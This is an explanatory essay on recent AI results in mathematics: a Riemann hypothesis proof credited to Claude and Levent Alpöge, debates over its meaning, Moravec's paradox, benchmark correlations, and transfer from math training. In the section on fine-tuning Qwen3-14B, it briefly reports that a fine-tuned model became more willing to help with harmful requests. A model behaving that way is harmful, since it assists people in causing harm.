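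People contributed much more to some results than to others. *Quanta* reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof took months of guidance from an expert. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints extracts from Alpöge's note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In them, Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

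Alpöge's example involves an older proof of a related result, by Sergei Stepanov, which depends on counting how many times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. The plan was to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for primes up to X the chain should be √X steps long. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. If his account is accurate, the model was contributing ideas as well as filling in details. But this is one man's account of his employer's product, and outsiders couldn't try the model because it was an unreleased version of Claude.

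The proof also relied on Mathlib, which hundreds of people had built, and on much of the number theory of the past fifty years. But any human proof would have relied on that number theory too.

### Much sooner than expected

Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. In July it had been in the 2040s. According to Häggström, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier. A version of Claude estimated the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. As Mowshowitz points out, some of the Metaculus forecasters had probably not updated their estimates for a while, but even the most recent estimates would not have been close to 2026.

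Simon's forecast for chess was about thirty years too early, but these forecasts were too late. Only days or weeks beforehand, people who had watched AI solve hundreds of open problems in October still expected this one to last for years. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that at a dinner the night before, someone suggested it would take several more years, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Afterwards, the price on one betting market implied a better than even chance that P versus NP would be settled before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier.

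One response was that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of AI, accepted this but said that much better methods for building AI might also be easier than expected.

### Is a proof nobody understands a proof?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that AI has really solved these problems. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two things that mathematicians want from a proof, a chain of valid steps that a machine could check and an argument that people can grasp, explain to each other and use to make further progress. A proof used to provide both, because nobody could produce a long and correct one without understanding its main ideas. With AI, a proof can be valid without anyone understanding it, and De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution needs both. They made this argument about Navier–Stokes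 and repeated it for the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

They are right that mathematicians want more than a verdict, but "empty" goes too far. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold without that assumption. A proof also doesn't have to stay unreadable. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu used AI heavily in a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and wrote it up for people to read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, called this the most "digested" of the three results announced on 20 November, and the Riemann proof the least. Mathematicians also argued over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, and mostly stopped once they were used to computers.

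Their historical point matters more for judging the machine. If a person had produced a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, we could be certain she understood a great deal of number theory. We can't assume this of a machine, which may have reached the proof by trying far more things than a person could. Alpöge's story about the chain of theta lifts suggests that Claude had more than persistence. The proof itself can't show this, since a checker accepts it however the machine found it.

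In late 2025, before most of these results, Tao had suggested the name "artificial general cleverness" for this, meaning an ability to solve many kinds of hard problem by improvised means, which might include brute force or tricks picked up from the training data. He thought the tools of the time were developing this cleverness, but doubted they were close to genuine general intelligence. He thought cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much less closely tied in AI.

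### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, a set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. They argued that famous problems were valuable because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook, and solutions were only a means to this understanding. They warned that companies that produce answers quickly could use up the problems without producing the ideas, and often leave no time to credit the people whose work they built on.

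A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had described how this might happen with Navier–Stokes. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer itself would change little in practice, but Tao (2026) feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further progress.

The medallists' defence of mathematics also bears on what we can learn about a machine from a problem it solves. Solving a problem was a sure sign of insight when there was no other way to solve it. The Clay Institute wrote its prize rules at that time, and in early December it still hadn't decided whether to pay for the Riemann hypothesis, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

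The mathematician Kit Yates drew a bolder conclusion in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He expects people to remember November 2026 as when AI surpassed them at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking, and he compares it to AlphaGo's move 37. If he means finding proofs, the October results support him better than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does, since most of them needed only a prompt. But the medallists would reply that finding proofs is only part of mathematics.

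### A warning sign, or another Deep Blue?

In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Two years later he was one of the first people to check an AI's proof of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that no other mathematical result had been named so often in advance as a warning sign. He had thought it reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but people had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a test before AI proved it.

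Aaronson made a similar argument in September, after Navier–Stokes. Twenty years earlier, he and his sceptical colleagues had dismissed talk of AI taking over the world and said the time to panic would be when AI started solving Millennium Problems. He thought honesty now required him to stick to that.

Naming a test in advance keeps people from changing it later, but the test may still be a bad one. Kasparov and Hofstadter also named theirs in advance, and they were wrong about what a champion chess machine would be able to do. Yudkowsky inferred less than they did. He expected the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and one of those things is building better AI. Häggström agreed, and this worried him more than the future of his profession.

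The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the proof was amazing but that many people had misread it. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) compares it to Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose use of brute force that led to little else. Marcus stresses that Lean and Mathlib are useless for most work in biology or business, where no program can confirm that an answer is right. He also argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed Alpöge.

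The last argument is weak, because nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis without Claude either, and we don't usually doubt people's general intelligence for needing help with that proof. The comparison with Deep Blue is only half right, because Lean is a special-purpose tool, but a language model that can use it is not a special-purpose machine as Deep Blue was.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both think these methods work best where a machine can test its answers, but they disagree about how much that covers. Marcus lists medicine, robotics and business as fields where such testing is difficult. Yudkowsky's argument requires it to be possible in only one more field, AI research. People there can often measure whether a new method produces a better model, though a large experiment may cost millions of dollars and take weeks.

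## Why do machines find some hard things easy and some easy things hard?

In August 2026, three months before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a company was renting out a robot housekeeper that a person still had to steer by remote control. Almost anyone can tidy a room, while almost nobody can prove a famous conjecture. AI researchers have known since the 1970s that machines often find what is hard for people easier than what is easy for people. They disagree about why, and so make different guesses about how long this will last.

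### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already reason about as well as college freshmen. The roboticist Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 his university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

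Minsky and Papert built a block-stacking robot at MIT in the late 1960s. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, describes the hundreds of small programs it needed. Some found the edges of the blocks in the camera's picture or recognised the robot's own hand. Others checked by touch whether a block was where it seemed to be, or checked that each planned step had happened. The robot also needed a way to avoid taking blocks out of the tower it was building. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", and that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard.

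Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, blamed his colleagues' idea of intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he wrote that they had equated it with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and symbolic integration. They had left out what a four-year-old does without effort, such as telling a cup from a chair. In the 1980s Brooks had set out to build robots that sensed and acted without reasoning.

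### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. These parts work without our noticing, and everyone has them, so we don't think of seeing as a skill. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we do it with parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes.

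Moravec (2000) argues in *Ripples and Puddles* that arithmetic is hard for people because we are badly equipped for it, and that a few cogwheels in Pascal's machine could add better than a person. He gives the example of a clerk doing sums, who recognises digits with an ability that once picked out berries and mushrooms. She has to ignore the noise down the hall and the smell of the ink, though alertness to such things kept her ancestors alive. Dropping a single digit may also spoil her whole calculation, whereas a gatherer could drop a berry without harm.

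Moravec wrote that the brain encodes a billion years of experience of the world. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this captures something important but needs correcting, because the human genome has only about three billion letters, far too few to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections. Evolution could have improved the brain's layout and its ways of learning, but each child still has to learn most of what she knows.

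Erdil also argues that a skill's age isn't enough to explain how hard it is for machines. Evolution refines a skill only if being better at it helps an animal survive and reproduce. Communication is very old, but an animal that communicates well gains little when the others communicate badly. Human language is therefore a new skill by evolutionary standards, and Erdil was not surprised that fluent chatbots came before robots that can work on their own.

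Erdil suggests that we judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it. Mathematics seems harder than walking because the best mathematicians are many times more productive than ordinary ones, while nearly everyone walks about equally well. He therefore expected machines to take over first where the best people are far ahead of the rest. In December 2024 he listed the abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering among the early tasks, and expected machines to take longer to replace plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

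Two years later this looks like a good forecast. But Erdil also chose software engineering for its plentiful training data, so the forecast isn't a clean test of the evolutionary explanation.

### How much computing each skill needs

Moravec tried to put numbers on the difference. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It looks for edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. An efficient vision program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina takes

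1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

A computer would need to run about 1 billion instructions per second to match a single retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which suggests that matching it would take 100 trillion. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers used computers that ran about 1 million, a thousandth of what matching the retina alone would take. But a person working through a calculation step by step carries out less than one instruction per second, so these computers were over a million times faster than people at arithmetic.

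Chess falls in between. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought this estimate fitted, since Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he had no separate evidence for Kasparov's fraction, so the agreement between the two figures proves little.

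Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected cheap computers to become powerful enough for a humanlike robot in the 2020s.

Erdil estimates that an H100, a chip widely used to run AI, has roughly the raw processing power of a human brain. If robots had lacked only computing power, they should by now be as good with their hands as people are.

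Moravec was also wrong about everyday knowledge. In 1991 he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it knew nothing of people, diseases or bicycles. In 2000 he expected reasoning programs to lack broad common sense, even in words alone, for decades, and robots that could see and move to acquire it first. Large language models can now explain why antibiotics won't fix a bicycle, though they learned this without bodies.

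### What a machine can learn from

The models' training text helps explain their everyday knowledge. Lenat, who had written AM and EURISKO, spent years on Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. His team expected to need over 100 million statements. Language models picked up much of the same knowledge from text people had written for other purposes. But people rarely write about how they move their fingers when they fold a shirt, and most couldn't describe it if they tried, so a robot has far less to learn from.

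Another advantage of mathematics is that a program can check the answers with little computation and near certainty. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 1,000 times and gets it right ten times, mostly by luck. A proof checker such as Lean picks out those ten, and training makes the reasoning behind them more likely, so the model succeeds more often in the next round. If a person or another model judged the attempts instead and wrongly accepted one failure in a hundred, about ten of the 990 failures would get through, and about half of what the model learned from would be wrong.

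The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that AI may be limited in law by the lack of a quick way to check its work. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won each of them, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out which were good.

Robots have a similar problem, because practice is slow. A thousand attempts at folding a shirt, at a minute each, take almost 17 hours, and somebody has to unfold the shirt after each attempt. In 1991 Moravec proposed that robots practise in simulation, so that one could learn to cook beef Stroganoff without hitting its elbow on a real cupboard. He recognised that good simulators would take a lot of patient work, since they would need details like the force required to turn a tap.

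Checking explains much about the proofs of 2026, but less about the machines Moravec and Minsky knew. The Logic Theorist, SAINT and Deep Blue didn't learn by trial and error, yet they were far ahead of the robots of their day. Their programmers could write down the rules of logic, calculus and chess, but couldn't say how they themselves recognised a cup. This supports part of the evolutionary explanation. If our oldest skills are also the least conscious, they are the hardest to put into words, and so the hardest to program by hand or learn from text.

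### Robots in the home

Humanoid robots have become good athletes. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats doing the laundry as the real test. This is roughly what the checking explanation predicts, because a computer can easily check how fast a robot ran and whether it fell over.

De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that a San Francisco woman tried a robot housekeeper from Tau Robotics, rented at $30 an hour, and thought it did a solid job. A human operator controlled it from elsewhere. If a person can clean a home through a robot's cameras and arms, its body is probably good enough for at least some of the work. The robot still needed a way to see and move without the operator. Recordings of operators at work could supply some of the missing training data.

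Other companies have plans that are hard to judge. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) describes a Wuhan firm that planned to lend 100 humanoid robots to ordinary households from the third quarter of the year. The firm's promotional video shows a robot making a bed and stir-frying tomatoes and eggs, but a company's own video is weak evidence of what its robot would do in a stranger's kitchen. In October, Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) still described a humanoid cleaning service as a bet that robots could cope with clutter and unpredictability, which earlier machines had handled poorly.

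Self-driving cars have got much further. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that they are now much safer than human drivers. Driving was hard for machines, as expected, because it takes perception and movement. But roads vary less than kitchens do, and a car doesn't have to pick anything up.

### Did researchers choose the examples?

Narayanan's main criticism is that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. He thinks researchers have looked at only some of the possibilities:

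| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting which songs will be hits |

If tasks were spread evenly over the four boxes, you could not predict whether a task is hard for machines from whether it is hard for people. But researchers rarely discuss noughts and crosses, because it is too easy to be interesting, or predicting hits, because no one is making progress. If we ignore those two boxes, every remaining task is easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, so the paradox looks like a general rule.

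This is a strong objection to using the paradox for forecasts, but a weaker defence of the idea that a machine that can do hard things must also be able to do easy ones. If difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines, a machine's proof of a famous theorem gives us no reason to expect that it can play football. Whether or not the paradox holds, a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

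Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. He points out that early reasoning programs worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules, and he calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. He wrote this in January 2026, and that year's mathematical results make "myth" hard to defend for proofs. His distinction between closed and open problems has held up better, because a proof in Lean also follows fixed rules.

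### An exam in easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google, tests today's models on 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge, usually in about a minute. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

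The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each question six times. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

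If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had that accuracy but scored 92.4% for consistency, because most of its errors came from a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% to 97.5%, but on visual questions it rose only from 67% to 70%. A model can find an arithmetic mistake by rechecking its steps, but that doesn't help if it saw five mugs where there were four.

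The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than any of the top five models, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four people got right. The researchers never asked anyone the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how people would do if they had to answer it 16 times in a row.

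People and models found different things hard. On a larger set of 315 draft questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%). On the original questions included in the exam, the 18 models showed the reverse order, from 98% on mathematics and rule-following to 83% on vision. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This looks like the first real measurement of Moravec's paradox, but Narayanan's objection applies. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if people should find it easy and at least one model had got it wrong, so from the start they had largely excluded two of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for models.

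### Jagged abilities

AI researchers call a system's performance "jagged" when it is very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) produced this pattern from scratch with the 15 puzzle, in which you slide numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

Bhatia trained a small language model only on solutions to this puzzle. Each solution was a string of symbols that gave the starting board, the number of the tile to move at each step, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. A conventional program supplied a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards. After training, the model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorised the solutions, because there are over ten trillion possible boards.

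Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to stop. It made its first wrong moves with high confidence, giving them a probability of over 97%.

The model had trouble with nearly finished boards because of its training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. The model had passed through nearly finished boards at the end of every solution, but it had never had to start from one. People learn to finish nearly solved boards first, and anyone who can solve a badly scrambled board can also finish one that is almost done.

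Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure, just as retraining KataGo on rings of stones helped against the attacks it had seen. A large language model learns from far more varied material and has fewer such gaps, but it can still fall into familiar patterns. In about 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a well-known puzzle and solved the original version.

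The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks we lack good ways to find such gaps. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works differently from ours, and that we should study it with methods psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was actually watching the questioner, whose posture changed when its taps reached the right number. Giving the horse more sums would never have revealed this, but using a questioner who didn't know the answer did. Bhatia's easy boards were a similar kind of test, since 3,000 more random boards would have told him very little.

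### How quickly the gaps can close

Recognising objects in pictures was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012 programs suddenly got much better at it, and people stopped using the example. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind this advance in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but needed faster chips to make them work. The need for faster chips supports Moravec, who had blamed slow computers since the 1970s.

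The remaining weaknesses in vision are also shrinking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was consistently right on 30.5% of the visual sets in Humanity's First Exam, and the next version, Fable 5.2, was consistently right on 62.4%. Narayanan thinks it is false comfort to assume that robots will stay clumsy because robotics is hard. Anyone who assumed the same about object recognition in 2011 was proved wrong within two years.

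## Do AI systems that are better at mathematics do better at other things?

Among large language models, skill at mathematics correlates with other skills at least as strongly as it does among schoolchildren. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 models and found that scores on a set of mathematics questions correlated at 0.80 with scores on questions about European history. Among the schoolchildren Spearman studied, mathematics and French correlated at 0.67.

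We can't tell from that figure whether learning mathematics makes a model better at history. The models that did well at both may have done so because they were bigger. To find out, researchers have to train a model on mathematics and see how its other abilities change. The results of those experiments have been much less clear-cut.

### The same models tend to lead on most tests

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together accounted for 82% of the differences between models, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, predicting text and reasoning. Mathematics problems belonged to the reasoning factor. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so the factors were not independent. But 29 models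 are very few for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

With their much larger sample, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor that accounted for 66% of the differences in scores on 12 tests. In people, the g factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%. The set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96. However, five of the 12 tests were mathematical, so the factor was partly a mathematics factor. Many of the tests were also far longer than any test a person would sit through, which reduces the effect of luck and so raises the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

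Newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the differences between 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 versions of recent models. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

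The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assumes that each model has one level of ability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, then finds the levels that best fit the actual scores. Because many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one that has no test in common with it. One number per model reproduces the scores well. When Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 between two of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between two of different kinds. So a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark in another subject almost as well as on one in the same subject.

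### Why would language models have a common factor?

If every pupil in a school, from age five to eighteen, took a spelling test and a long-jump test, the scores would correlate strongly because older children spell better and jump further, even though practising one doesn't improve the other. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of similar ages, such as the English children who all took their reasoning tests at 11. Samples of language models have a similar problem because they mix small models with large ones and old with new. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

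Differences in the amount of computing used for training can alone produce a large correlation between scores in different subjects. If scores in mathematics and history each correlate at 0.7 with the amount of computing used, and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove this effect using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks and each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. When he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the pattern but not most of it. Differences in training data may still explain the remaining correlation, because models with the same number of parameters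 can differ greatly in the amount and quality of the data they learned from.

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models any more, so Zhu used the release date instead. Controlling for release date cut the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate this fall precisely, and the true figure could be anything from zero to about 33 percentage points.

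The explanations psychologists proposed for g have rough counterparts in AI systems. Model size and computing power could be a common cause, like Spearman's mental energy. Nearly all the models learned from much the same internet text, so different tests may draw on the same material, as in Thomson's theory. Or progress in one subject might help with others, as in mutualism.

Language models may also do well in many subjects at once for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Their developers want high scores on everything and may work on each subject separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" explanation and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability drives all the scores. Benchmark results would look roughly the same under either explanation.

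In late 2025, Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation. A general component accounted for about half the differences between models, and a second component accounted for less. Models that scored high on the second were good at working independently with computer tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, which apparently had not been enough to make Claude exceptional at mathematics. A year later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have worked on mathematics in the meantime, or general progress may have improved Claude's mathematics too. We can't tell which from the scores.

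The common factor may also be shrinking. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, split models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks. The largest factor accounted for 92% of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. This would fit with models becoming more specialised, but the first group had eight models and the second had four, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

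All these samples consist of language models, so the correlations give us reason to expect other abilities from a machine that is good at mathematics only if it is a language model. AlphaZero played chess very well but could not have answered any of the history questions.

### Abilities that the correlations miss

A model can score highest on every benchmark and still be unable to do something that any adult can do. An ability that every model lacks doesn't affect the correlations between benchmark scores, just as an ability that every pupil has doesn't affect the correlations between school marks.

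Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten abilities, each worth ten points. It earned full marks for mathematics, zero for storing new long-term memories, and 47 of the 80 points for the other eight abilities, an average of about six out of ten. Its mathematics score was therefore a poor guide to its other scores, even though GPT-5 was among the best models of its day on a wide range of benchmarks.

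GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models have different strengths and weaknesses. Humanity's First Exam covers fewer abilities but includes a more recent model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was much more reliable at mathematics and rule-following than at questions about pictures. Most factor analyses could not have found a gap like this. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, and Zhu excluded the only benchmark with pictures because too few models had been tested on it.

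### Training a model on mathematics

There are two common ways to train a language model on mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it tries the problems itself, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two. They first tested more than 20 open models, which anyone can download, that other people had trained to reason. For each one they calculated a transferability index:

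index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

An index of 100 means the other tests improved as much as mathematics did, and a negative index means they got worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those trained on worked solutions, which often had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

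These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems using each method. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four tests of each kind.

| Kind of test | Before training | After learning from solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
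| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

When a model was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, two tests accounted for most of its measured improvement on other tasks. The index for other reasoning was about 80, but it falls to about 15 without a test of planning, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of over 500%. The index for tasks that need little reasoning was 29, and it falls to about 5 without a test of answering questions in conversation, on which the model started at 10%. Starting scores that low probably mean that the model often failed to answer in the form the test required, and a model can learn to use the required form from training on almost anything.

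Other gains are harder to dismiss because the model had not practised those kinds of problems. Its score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on coding problems.

Huan and colleagues think learning from solutions does damage because it changes so much of how the model writes. When they asked for a resignation email, learning from solutions had changed the model's word preferences at 158 places in the text, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. The model that learned from solutions favoured words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for working through a difficult equation.

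### The method matters less than it seemed

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. When they trained Qwen3-14B on 20,000 long solutions, going through them once, the model improved at mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere, as in earlier studies. When they went through the solutions eight times, scores in several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended well above where they had started. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%. However, the model also became more willing to help with harmful requests.

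Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't always help with other tasks either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the strategies that training encourages. Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies in its attempts at a question before training, and 2.66 afterwards. Tasks that need a strengthened strategy become easier, while those that need a neglected one become harder. Two models that initially favour different strategies can therefore improve and worsen at different tasks after the same training. The researchers' mathematical model rests on strong simplifying assumptions, but it accounts for results that otherwise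 look contradictory.

### What carries over?

Ren and colleagues made one of their training sets entirely from solutions to a number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 9 + 3 × 5 to make 24. The solutions included dead ends, checks and fresh starts. After Qwen3-14B was trained on them, its score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% in graduate-level science and from 37.5% to 43.8% in coding. The game contains no science, so the model had presumably learned a way of working through problems, including how to check a result and go back when it was wrong.

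A model can also learn this way of working from coding problems. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on long solutions to coding problems instead, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 60.3%. Training on mathematics had raised it to 66.0%.

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching mathematics to language models, using eight tests of general reasoning. It found that the style of the solutions used in training made a large difference. Training on short solutions to school problems raised one model's score on such problems from 40.7% to 72.4%, but that model did worse than a comparison model on six of the eight general tests. Training on large amounts of mathematical text helped another model on six of the eight. A model trained on just 817 problems, with long solutions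 that included checks of the work, scored about a tenth higher, in relative terms, on both graduate-level science and logic questions. It also wrote much longer answers in other subjects, so it had apparently learned to reason at greater length.

Even within mathematics, how well a language model's skill transfers from one problem to another can depend more on the method of reasoning than on the topic. For *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 problems that combined two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), with two methods. One method was double counting. If every guest at a party reports how many hands they shook, the reports add up to twice the number of handshakes, so the total must be even. The other method was to look for an invariant, a quantity that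 no allowed step can change.

This gave four groups of problems. For each target group, Goudarzi and colleagues trained one copy of a model on problems with the same method but the other topic, and another copy on problems with the same topic but the other method. Every group was the target in turn, so a group with unusually good training problems could not favour either kind of training. Across five small models, the copies trained on the same method scored an average of 10.8 percentage points higher than those trained on the same topic. In a second set of 800 problems, with different topics and methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Training on the same method helped more even though problems on the same topic were worded more alike. One of the models did worse after training on the same topic with the other method than it did without any of this training.

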